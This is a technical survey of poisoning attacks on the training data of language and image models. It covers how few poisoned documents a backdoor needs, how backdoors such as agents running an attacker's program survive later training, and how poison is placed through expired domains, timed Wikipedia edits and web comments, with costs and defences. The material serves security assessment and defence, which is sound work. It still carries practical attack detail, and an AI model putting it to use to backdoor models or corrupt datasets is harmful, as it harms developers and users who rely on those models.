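In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (weights). They trained each model on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which the simulated attacker wrote 0.1%, or 100 million. The attacker couldn't choose where in the data the poisoned documents appeared, and didn't know the model's design or how it would be trained later.

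The researchers then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on sample answers, and direct preference optimization, which trains it to favour the better of two answers. They tried four attacks, each on its own set of models.

| Attack | Intended behaviour | Result after the later training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Produce gibberish after a trigger | Gibberish for up to 100% of prompts |
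| Context extraction | Repeat the prompt, which may be private, after a trigger | All but the smallest model leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Belief manipulation | Favour a chosen product or a false fact, with no trigger | A consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |
| Jailbreaking | Comply with harmful requests after a trigger | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

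The jailbreak failed because the models never learned it, not because the later training removed it. A model can produce gibberish without any skill, but it has to write coherently to answer a harmful request. Zhang and colleagues suspect that jailbreaking needs more samples than the other attacks.

The denial-of-service attack worked about as well with 0.01% of the training data poisoned as with 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect on the finished chatbots. The researchers considered even 0.1% practical for an attacker. Earlier work had estimated that someone could alter at least 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, and Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their source dataset, so Wikipedia edits alone could poison up to 0.27% of the data.

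However, all the models trained on the same amount of data, so 0.1% always meant 100 million tokens. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens mattered.

### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the number of poisoned documents from their share of the training data by giving larger models more clean data but the same number of poisoned documents. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They tested each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data, and ran each test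 three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with an excerpt of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a long run of randomly chosen tokens. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it on a pretrained model without fine-tuning it first.

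To measure an attack's success, the researchers had each model continue 300 texts it hadn't trained on, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is per token, so it would be 100 if every token had a probability of 1%. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably degraded.

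The attack failed on every model with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at all four model sizes with 250, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Training on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest model did not protect the largest one.

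The minimum may be lower than 250. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts of the attack's progress during training. In the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The attack may therefore start to work with only slightly more than the 100 documents that proved too few.

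#### A second behaviour

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, because its developers released intermediate versions from which anyone can resume training. They resumed training from the halfway point and varied the poisoned share of the new data from 0.1% to 5%. Models that saw the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often, whatever the share.

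The attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of samples a training program processes before each adjustment to the model's weights. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. A real attacker's documents would normally be spread thinly across the data, so this shouldn't hinder an attack much.

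In another test, the researchers took versions of Pythia from early, middle and late in its training and gave each a few batches made up entirely of poisoned samples. All three switched language reliably after four batches, or about 4,100 samples, even though the last had seen about four times as much clean data as the first. Filling whole batches with poisoned samples explains some of the difference between this figure and 250, but the difference still shows that "near-constant" describes one attack in one set-up. The number of samples needed can change a great deal when the behaviour or the training method changes.

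#### Fine-tuning

The same pattern appears in attacks on fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests if a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, the number of poisoned samples still largely determined how often the attack worked.

They also poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The language-switching attack passed an 80% success rate with between 50 and 90 poisoned samples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. The researchers fitted a formula to these runs, with *n* for the total number of samples and *k* for the number of poisoned ones:

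success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*)

If *n* grows from 1,000 to 100,000, *k* has to rise by ln(ln 50,000 / ln 500) / −ln 0.9, or about five samples, to keep the success rate the same. The formula is better at predicting how *k* grows with *n* than at predicting *k* itself. For 80% success it gives 32 samples in the smallest dataset and 37 in the largest, but some runs needed more. The researchers warn that small changes to their data could produce a different equation.

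The fine-tuning settings mattered much more than the amount of clean data. The learning rate controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. When the researchers cut it to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. An outside attacker can't see this setting and would have to add extra samples to be safe.

Later fine-tuning experiments support the view that the number of poisoned samples matters, but they disagree widely about how many an attack needs. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 for models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 samples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor for software agents in 161 fine-tuning runs, and none succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned samples.

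### Count and share in numbers

If a dataset has *D* tokens and the attacker contributes *N* documents of *L* tokens each, the poisoned share is

s = N × L / D

An attacker who needs a fixed share of the dataset must therefore write documents in proportion to its size. If the number of documents matters instead, the attacker writes the same 250 for a dataset of any size, and their share shrinks as the dataset grows. The following table uses 1,680 tokens per document. The last row is a hypothetical larger dataset on which nobody has run the test.

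| Training data | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.000004% | 6 million |

For the largest dataset, the two assumptions differ by a factor of about 24,000. Assuming a fixed share can also make an attack look easier than it is. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect at shares as low as 0.001%, which would be only 71 documents in the smallest dataset in the table, but Souly and colleagues failed with 100.

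The two studies' results agree better when both are measured in tokens. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or about 600 documents of 1,680 tokens. The effect was no longer clear at a tenth of that share, or about 60 documents. The later study's range of 100 to 250 documents falls between these two figures. The comparison is rough because the earlier study's documents were written as conversations and its models went through chat training.

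Clean data offers so little protection plausibly because it hardly ever contains the trigger. In the garage example, honest messages never mentioned Lake Orta, so a thousand more would have taught the model nothing about how to respond to the phrase. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution.

The poisoned share of the training data still matters if the attacker wants to make a model worse for everybody. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share s of the pretraining data and measured how much the model's perplexity on clean text increased. The relative increase was roughly C × s^a, where C and a depend on the model and on how long it has trained. If the number of poisoned documents is fixed, s falls as the dataset grows, and so does the damage.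 This makes sense because every clean document counteracts general damage, while almost none counteracts a rare trigger. An assessor should therefore judge the feasibility of a backdoor by the number of poisoned documents it needs, and the feasibility of general sabotage by the share of the dataset that must be poisoned.

### Larger models and more harmful behaviours

Gibberish after a rare trigger is a nuisance, but most threats worth rating are more serious. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing vulnerable code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that producing gibberish with 250 documents doesn't prove that anyone could make a frontier model steal data with as few.

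Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained them on clean data to carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make such an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. They used two kinds of trigger, a string of odd characters and ordinary file paths that contain a certain company's name. The file paths are more worrying because users at that company would type them anyway.

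| Poisoned documents | Approximate tokens | Success rate in the finished agents |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50,000 | 0% |
| 2,500 | 500,000 | 0–1.4% |
| 50,000 | 10 million | 0.6–20.8% |
| About 500,000 | 100 million | 2.1–92.7% |

The ranges cover different model sizes and triggers. A prompt counts as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts, because a real attacker would get many chances. The best result was 92.7% by this measure and 50.9% per attempt.

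The top row appears to contradict the earlier study but isn't directly comparable to it, because these documents were much shorter, at about 200 tokens each. The row with 2,500 documents is a fairer comparison, since they hold slightly more text in total than the 250 in the gibberish experiment. That amount of text reliably produced gibberish, but it produced the harmful command for at most 1.4% of prompts.

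Even so, a fixed number of documents might be enough for this attack too, if that number is much larger. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether 500,000 documents would still work in a dataset a hundred times the size. They also ran each test with fewer documents only once, and the results were erratic. With 50,000 documents and the same kind of trigger, the 1.7-billion model reached 20.8% and the 4-billion model only 0.8%.

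How the attacker wrote the documents also made a large difference to the success rate. One set of documents imitated conversations in which an assistant runs the command. Another stated in ordinary prose, in the style of manuals or change logs, that the command belongs with the trigger. At the same 0.1% share, in the largest model and with the file-path trigger, the imitated conversations gave a success rate of 3.2% and the prose gave 92.7%. An assessor who relies on a published count should check what kind of document it refers to, because more effective documents can reduce the number an attack needs.

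#### Model size

With the file-path trigger and 0.1% of the data poisoned, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and 92.7% in the larger ones. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar effect of model size in fine-tuning, where a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

Other results show no such trend. In *ToxScreen* (2026), which covers models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, success depended on the target behaviour and the particular model. An attack that made models misclassify text had a success rate at or near 100% on models of 1 and 4 billion parameters and was still strong at 70 billion, but it mostly failed on Llama-3.1-8B. That model was also the easiest to poison so that it stopped refusing harmful requests. An attack that shifted the tone of answers worked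 at 12 billion parameters but not at all at 7 or 70 billion.

The pretraining experiments cited here use models of at most 13 billion parameters, so any claim about how easy or hard the largest commercial models are to poison is an extrapolation. The available results give an assessor no reason to lower a feasibility rating because a model is large.

### What later training leaves of a backdoor

Developers usually keep training a model after it has trained on the poisoned data. Souly and colleagues trained the backdoored Pythia models on clean data for at least 1,700 more batches. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned samples. They compared only three mixtures, so they didn't conclude which kind makes a backdoor last longest. In a separate run, they poisoned five batches near the end of Pythia's training and then finished it with clean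 data. The attack's success rate fell quickly at first, then more and more slowly. Over the same period, the model stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, which made the backdoor harder to discover by accident.

Clean fine-tuning can be more thorough. When the researchers put all the poisoned samples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, about 100,000 clean samples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. They also imitated safety training by teaching models to answer German questions in English, the opposite of the backdoor. This almost eliminated the backdoor behaviour in Pythia, and about 100 such samples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%. These results are encouraging for developers who know what to train against, but those who don't know about the backdoor may have no such samples.

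The backdoor also remained after Hu and colleagues gave their agents more usual kinds of clean training. In the largest model, with the file-path trigger, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, in which the model gets rewards for completing tasks. The rate had averaged only 30.2% right after pretraining, because the model had not yet been trained on the format in which agents receive requests. A developer who tests for backdoors only right after pretraining could therefore miss one that later training makes usable.

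Later training seems to remove more of an attack's effect when the attack has no trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that plant a preference for one option over another. In a model with 65 million parameters, a poisoned share of 0.1% raised the preference by 18.6 percentage points, and 7.4 points remained after supervised fine-tuning. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect. The agents showed the opposite trend, with larger models retaining more.

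An assessor can't assume that clean training will remove a backdoor or that it won't. Breier and Hou's rule about evidence suggests counting clean training as a defense only if the developer has planted a similar backdoor in a test model and shown that the same training removes it.

### The effect on the rating factors

The evidence changes the points for elapsed time the most. If an attacker must write 0.1% of a dataset of 10 trillion tokens, producing six million documents and finding places for them might well take several months (17 points) and specialized equipment (4 points). These two factors alone would make the feasibility low. If 250 documents are enough, one person with a home computer can prepare them within a day or so, and the same two factors add 0 or 1 point. The figure of 250 applies to gibberish and perhaps to other simple behaviours. For a backdoor like the one in the agents,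 the assessor should allow time to produce hundreds of thousands of varied documents. A language model can write them, and Hu and colleagues have published their code, so a later attacker wouldn't have to repeat the research.

If the number of poisoned documents needed doesn't depend on model size, an attacker can rehearse on a small model, so equipment also becomes less of an obstacle. The smallest model in the agent experiments took 2.2 days to pretrain on eight data-centre processors. An attacker could rent those, and they count as specialized equipment at most. Rehearsing on a full-sized commercial model would require the resources of a large laboratory. However, the backdoor that worked on 92.7% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model worked on only 13.1% in the smallest one, so an attacker who rehearsed on a small model might give up on a recipe that would have succeeded on a larger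 one.

Needing fewer documents doesn't change the window of opportunity. In all the pretraining experiments, the researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, and Anthropic considers the findings "somewhat less useful for attackers" for this reason. It argues that attackers were always limited mainly by the difficulty of getting material they control into a training set, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. The experiments didn't compare one very long page with 250 short ones, so that last point is untested. But the main argument holds, because an attacker with no way into the data gains nothing from a lower requirement. An attacker who does have a way in must also allow for documents lost before training. If one in ten reaches the final dataset, the attacker has to place about 2,500 to end up with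 250.

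## How easily an attacker can place samples in public training data

An outsider has to get poisoned samples into the training data through a website, and an attempt fails if a moderator deletes the text, a crawler misses the page or a filter drops it. The inclusion probability, *p*, is the chance that one attempted injection ends up in the final training corpus. An attacker who needs *n* samples should expect to make about

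attempts = *n* / *p*

Researchers have studied three routes in enough detail to quantify them: buying web addresses that a dataset already lists, editing Wikipedia shortly before someone copies it, and commenting on other people's websites.

### Expired domains

Publishers of large image datasets often release only an index of web addresses and captions because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. A user may therefore download the images years after the publisher looked at them. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what a listed address serves in the meantime.

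Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied the simplest way to place samples in public training data, which is to take over expired domains that a dataset's index links to. When a domain's owner stops paying for the registration, anyone can register it and control what every address on it returns. The new owner can't alter the dataset's captions or add addresses to its index.

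The researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was selling, leaving out those that resellers had already taken. The results for five datasets give an idea of the range. The last two columns are minimums.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
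|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones can be exposed too. The researchers checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, 30 August 2022, and found that 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. Collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the first domains to expire before its release.

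At July 2023 prices, an attacker could buy control of at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. That is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M.

This attack works only if people are still downloading the datasets. To check, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, logged the requests they received, and returned an error message instead of an image. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's files under their control, including some from each of the six domains, and if at least half of its requests to their domains were for that dataset. These rules exclude ordinary web crawlers, but they also exclude anyone who spreads a download over several IP addresses, so the count is probably too low.

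The paper reports more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned over six months of tracking, or about 130 a month. It also says that the monitoring server ran for twelve months from August 2022. The count most likely dates from the paper's first version, which appeared in February 2023, six months after the server started.

#### What the replaced images did to a model

The researchers also tested whether an attacker who can't change the captions can still influence what a model learns. They used OpenCLIP, an open program for training models that match pictures with text, and their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten labels, such as "apple", and for each one found 1,000 pictures that had the word in their captions and were hosted on domains an attacker could buy. They replaced each label's 1,000 pictures with a single unrelated picture, so the model was trained repeatedly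 on that picture with captions containing the label.

Afterwards, the model assigned the chosen picture to the wrong label in six of the ten cases (60%). In a second attack, the researchers placed ten harmless pictures under captions that the index marks as unsafe, so that the content filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, would flag them as unsuitable for work. It flagged 90% of them, according to the paper's appendix. (The main text gives "above 90%", which is hard to get from ten pictures unless all ten succeed.) All these attacks shared one training run, so both percentages are rough.

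A thousand images are 0.00025% of the dataset, and $60 buys domains hosting about 40,000. However, the attacker can only use images whose captions contain the right word. The domains for all ten labels cost at most $1,000 in total, or about $100 per label.

Peer reviewers for a security conference in 2024 objected that the paper's attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so exposes no flaw in established security methods. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked this protection. The weakness is avoidable, but someone rating feasibility still has to find out whether the people who built a particular model avoided it.

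#### Content hashes and their cost

The missing protection is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file changes. The publisher would record each picture's hash in the index when collecting the picture. The user's software would recalculate the hash after downloading and discard any picture that doesn't match.

Checking each downloaded image against a cryptographic hash of the original stops split-view poisoning completely, but it also discards images that have only been resized, cropped or saved in another format. Carlini and colleagues measured the loss on CC-3M, for which they had the original images from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched, so requiring a match would discard two thirds of the original dataset. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of the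 images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that passes the check.

By the 2024 version of the paper, six of the ten datasets came with hashes of their images. The researchers had also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests to their domains. But the check is optional, and the publishers of LAION-400M also made their hashes optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

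Hashes protect a developer's copy of a dataset only if they were checked during the download, so the developer has to show an assessor that the check was on. It also matters when the publisher calculated the hashes. If COYO-700M's publisher had calculated them on the release day by downloading every image again, they would have matched whatever the expired domains were serving by then.

### Edits to Wikipedia

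Anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, but volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, so the attacker has to make the edit shortly before a scheduled snapshot of the site. This attack, called frontrunning poisoning, works because the snapshot keeps the change even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live page.

Wikipedia's snapshot schedule is easy to predict. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, forbids crawling of the live pages but publishes complete snapshots. Most language datasets that include Wikipedia use these snapshots. When Carlini and colleagues studied the process, a snapshot of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs each copied a block of articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikimedia published their progress, so an article's position in one snapshot was enough to predict roughly when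 it would be copied in the next. Most of the researchers' predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. They knew the true times only to within about another 30 minutes, so they assumed an attacker could predict when an article would be copied to within an hour.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" estimates how long a malicious Wikipedia edit lasts without making any test edits. The estimate is based on edits from January 2021 to June 2022 whose comments contain words that volunteers use when undoing a change. Volunteers had undone about half of the unwanted edits within five minutes, but 32% lasted more than an hour and about 10% more than a day. These figures exclude edits that nobody noticed, such as a plausible false sentence that was never removed, so they underestimate how long a careful attacker's edit would last.

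#### What the 6.5% estimate means

A malicious edit fails if it comes after the program has copied the article, or so early that a volunteer removes it before the copy is made. The researchers calculated each article's chance of an edit avoiding both problems, using the least favourable time within their margin of error. With the best timing, that chance averaged 6.5% across English Wikipedia.

The researchers describe 6.5% as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison, and the previous section's estimate of 0.27% of a whole dataset is based on that interpretation. An attacker would have to edit every article within about a day to poison that much. Wikipedia limits how fast a user can edit and bans vandals' IP addresses, and the researchers expect such measures to keep a real attacker well below 6.5%.

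The figure is more useful as the probability that a single well-timed edit ends up in a snapshot. Getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would take about 250 / 0.065 = 3,850 edits, nearly all made within a day, because volunteers will have removed most of the previous round before the next snapshot. That much vandalism from one account would be conspicuous, though a group with many accounts might manage it. An attacker who cares about a single article can also restore the edit each time a volunteer removes it, which the estimate doesn't account for.

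Smaller Wikipedia editions are often easier to poison. The researchers repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and got results from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Twenty-two of the 35 were more exposed than English. A small edition takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so the timing of its snapshots is more predictable. Models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia because there is less other text to train on.

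#### Random or delayed snapshots

If Wikimedia copied the articles in random order, an attacker would have to keep an edit in place for the whole day to be sure of success. Carlini and colleagues calculated that this would protect about 90% of articles, given that malicious edits last 2.5 hours on average. The other 10% is more than the 6.5% they estimated to be vulnerable under the present system, but 6.5% is a deliberately low estimate. The two numbers rest on different assumptions, so their difference doesn't measure how much the change would help.

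A delay looks more effective. Wikimedia could hold the snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Of the edits that volunteers eventually remove, they catch about 50% within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the number of bad edits left in the snapshot by a factor of five. Neither defence helps much against changes that look correct to a human reader or changes to articles that few people watch.

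Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but its 2024 version doesn't report any change to the snapshots. Developers don't have to wait for one, because Wikipedia's edit history is public. They could take a snapshot that is a few weeks old and drop whatever editors have since removed before training on it. An assessor could reasonably ask for evidence that a developer has done this.

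NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) is a joint information sheet from the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to the CADE project's summary, *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, the sheet covers split-view and frontrunning poisoning and the use of hashes to guard against altered data. The advice isn't binding, but CISA encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). An assessor can use the sheet to decide what to ask a supplier, but can't assume that the supplier follows it.

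### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia is a small part of a modern language model's training data. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training dataset, whereas 97% of the documents available for that dataset come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* therefore studies how attackers can add text to ordinary web pages through comment sections. It also checks whether the comments get past the filters that developers apply before training, which the study of expired domains and Wikipedia didn't do.

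The researchers call their method HalfLife. It splits the inclusion probability into three parts:

p = P(page accepts injections) × P(text is captured) × P(page passes the filters)

They estimated the first part from 181,857 pages in a Common Crawl release from late 2025. For the other two, they replaced real comments with their own in stored copies of pages and ran the edited pages through the tools used for Dolma 3. Their comments were short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They posted nothing on live websites, but they confirmed on private test sites that a posted comment appears in the text a crawler extracts.

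| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment is in the text extracted from the page | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The three filters together let through 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471, or about 5.5%, of the pages that reach them. The inclusion probability is then 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or about 0.13%. (The paper's introduction says 0.15%, but its results section agrees with the product.)

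What an attacker writes in a comment hardly seems to affect whether it passes the filters. Pages passed 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with planted ones. The researchers also had a language model, GPT-4.1, rewrite the comments over several rounds using the filters' decisions as feedback, but survival didn't improve significantly. The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the article above it.

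#### From 0.13% to 250 documents

If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a simple backdoor, the attacker has to try about 250 / 0.0013, or 190,000, pages. The attacker's program can skip the 96.6% of pages that have no comment section, which leaves 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or about 6,300, comments to post.

Some sites make posting harder than this calculation assumes. In a larger count of pages with comment sections, only about 23% accepted comments from people without an account. An attacker who used only those pages would have to look through more than 800,000 pages to post the same 6,300 comments, assuming they pass the filters as often as other pages do. The estimate also doesn't account for spam protection, moderators who delete a comment before the crawler arrives, or pages the crawler doesn't revisit. The researchers acknowledge that hidden protections may make their estimate too high.

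A bigger problem is that the figure of 250 comes from an experiment with documents of 1,680 tokens, mostly gibberish, while these comments have about 50 tokens each. 250 comments would therefore supply only 3% of the text used in the experiment. Nobody has tested whether the amount of text matters, but if it does, matching the experiment would take 8,400 comments in the final dataset, and an attacker would have to post more than 200,000 to get that many included.

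Gibberish is also unusually likely to disappear when developers have a language model rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training on it, as some now do. The researchers tried this on pages that had already passed all the filters. The garbled text survived in 1.2% of documents, and the string of characters meant to serve as a trigger in another attack survived in 6.7%. Fluent claims that one product is better than another survived in 65.3%. If a developer rewrote everything, the gibberish attack would need about 16 million pages instead of 190,000.

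A more harmful backdoor, which made software agents run a stranger's program, would require even more text. It worked well only with about 500,000 documents. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, that would take around 370 million pages and more than 12 million comments. The documents were ordinary prose, which should survive rewriting better than gibberish, but nobody has run them through the filters.

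#### The effect on trained models

The paper also tested how comments favouring one company over another affect a model. Later fine-tuning on clean data removed most of the effect in larger models, and all of it when the comments looked most natural. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, comments without "question" and "answer" labels raised the preference for the favoured company by 18.2 percentage points before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the preference was 0.3 points lower than in a clean model.

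The attacker therefore faces a tradeoff. Fluent opinions get through the filters and the rewriting but fade in later training, at least in these experiments. A gibberish backdoor lasts longer in the model but is much less likely to reach it if the developer rewrites the training data.

The test also used a generous amount of poison, up to 0.1% of all training tokens. An attacker who commented on every suitable page in the archive would affect 0.13% of the *documents*, but if each comment had 50 tokens and the average page had 1,000, the comments would make up less than 0.01% of the tokens. Even that would take about 68 million comments, because a Common Crawl release holds about two billion pages.

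#### Why advertisements fail

Buying advertisements gives an attacker practically no chance of getting text into Common Crawl, whatever the attacker spends, even though anyone can pay to have text shown on thousands of sites. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. Advertisements load only when a visitor's browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them. When the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser, most of the slots did fill, but the advertisements were in separate frames that the page's own text doesn't include.

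#### Filtering comments

The same paper suggests that developers remove comments or filter them more strictly than the rest of a page. Removing all comments would close this route but would also discard a lot of genuine discussion. Developers could also give less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts, or compare two crawls of the same page and examine what visitors added in between. Website owners could require an account or limit how often a visitor can post. WordPress, a publishing system, runs on 85% of the pages with comment sections, so safer default settings there would have a wide effect.

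These are still proposals. The filters the researchers tested evaluate each page as a whole and don't distinguish an article from the comments below it.

### Has anyone done it?

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images. In CC-3M, they found one such domain among those with more than ten images, and it belonged to a reseller that returned an advertisement for every request. They found none in LAION-400M, but that search was less conclusive because about three quarters of the dataset's domains served at least one altered image, and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand of them. They also lacked the original files, so they compared images by general similarity, and a carefully made poisoned image could pass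 as unchanged.

At least one project is now openly trying to poison training data. Poison Fountain, a protest project from January 2026, aims to get AI companies' crawlers to collect corrupted data. Futurism, citing The Register, reports that its members work for major US AI companies, but the only source for this is an anonymous participant. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes the aim as weakening models by distorting what they learn from. The project relies on willing website owners, so it doesn't need expired domains or comment sections. No measurement shows that its material has reached a training dataset, let alone harmed a model. This kind of general sabotage depends on the poisoned share of the data, and a small group would struggle to make that share large enough to weaken a model.

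The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that automatically republish propaganda. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the network has 182 domains and subdomains and publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, warned that this material was likely flooding the training data of language models, but it didn't measure how much had got in.

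*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, has the best measurement so far. It counted pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in Common Crawl and found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site had been growing since 2023, so its owners fully controlled its pages long before the crawler collected many of them. DFRLab attributes the later rise partly to how the site lists its pages for crawlers, and suspects that the crawler had come to treat the domain as more valuable.

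Forty thousand pages are a tiny fraction of two billion, but far more than 250. It is unknown whether a model has learned from them. DFRLab tests for this by giving a model the first sentence of an article and checking whether it continues with the rest. The largest suitable model it could use was Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data end in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed.

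The same test gave mixed results for older propaganda. The model reproduced a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, and Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Common Crawl saved only empty pages for most articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms, because their text loads through scripts. The same thing happens with advertisements.

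DFRLab concludes that training data have already been compromised. The RT result shows that propaganda can get from the archive into a commercial model, but not that the article changed the model's answers on other questions. A model's failure to recite a text also doesn't prove that it learned nothing from it. Chatbot tests can't settle the matter either, because many chatbots search the web before answering. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that the network's false claims affected the answers of major chatbots. But the chatbots may have found those claims in search results. If so, a developer can fix the problem by blocking the sites, without retraining the model.

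The Pravda network is evidence that a well-funded group can get tens of thousands of pages into the most widely used public archive by publishing them on its own sites. Nobody has shown that these pages pass a developer's filters or change how the model behaves.

### Factor levels for the three routes

No published assessment assigns points to these routes. The levels below use the strict time column and the window levels suggested earlier, and they assume that the attacker follows the published methods and that 1,000 images or 250 short texts are enough. They cover only the placing of samples, not the time spent waiting for a crawl or a training run.

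| Factor | Expired domains | Wikipedia edits | Web comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
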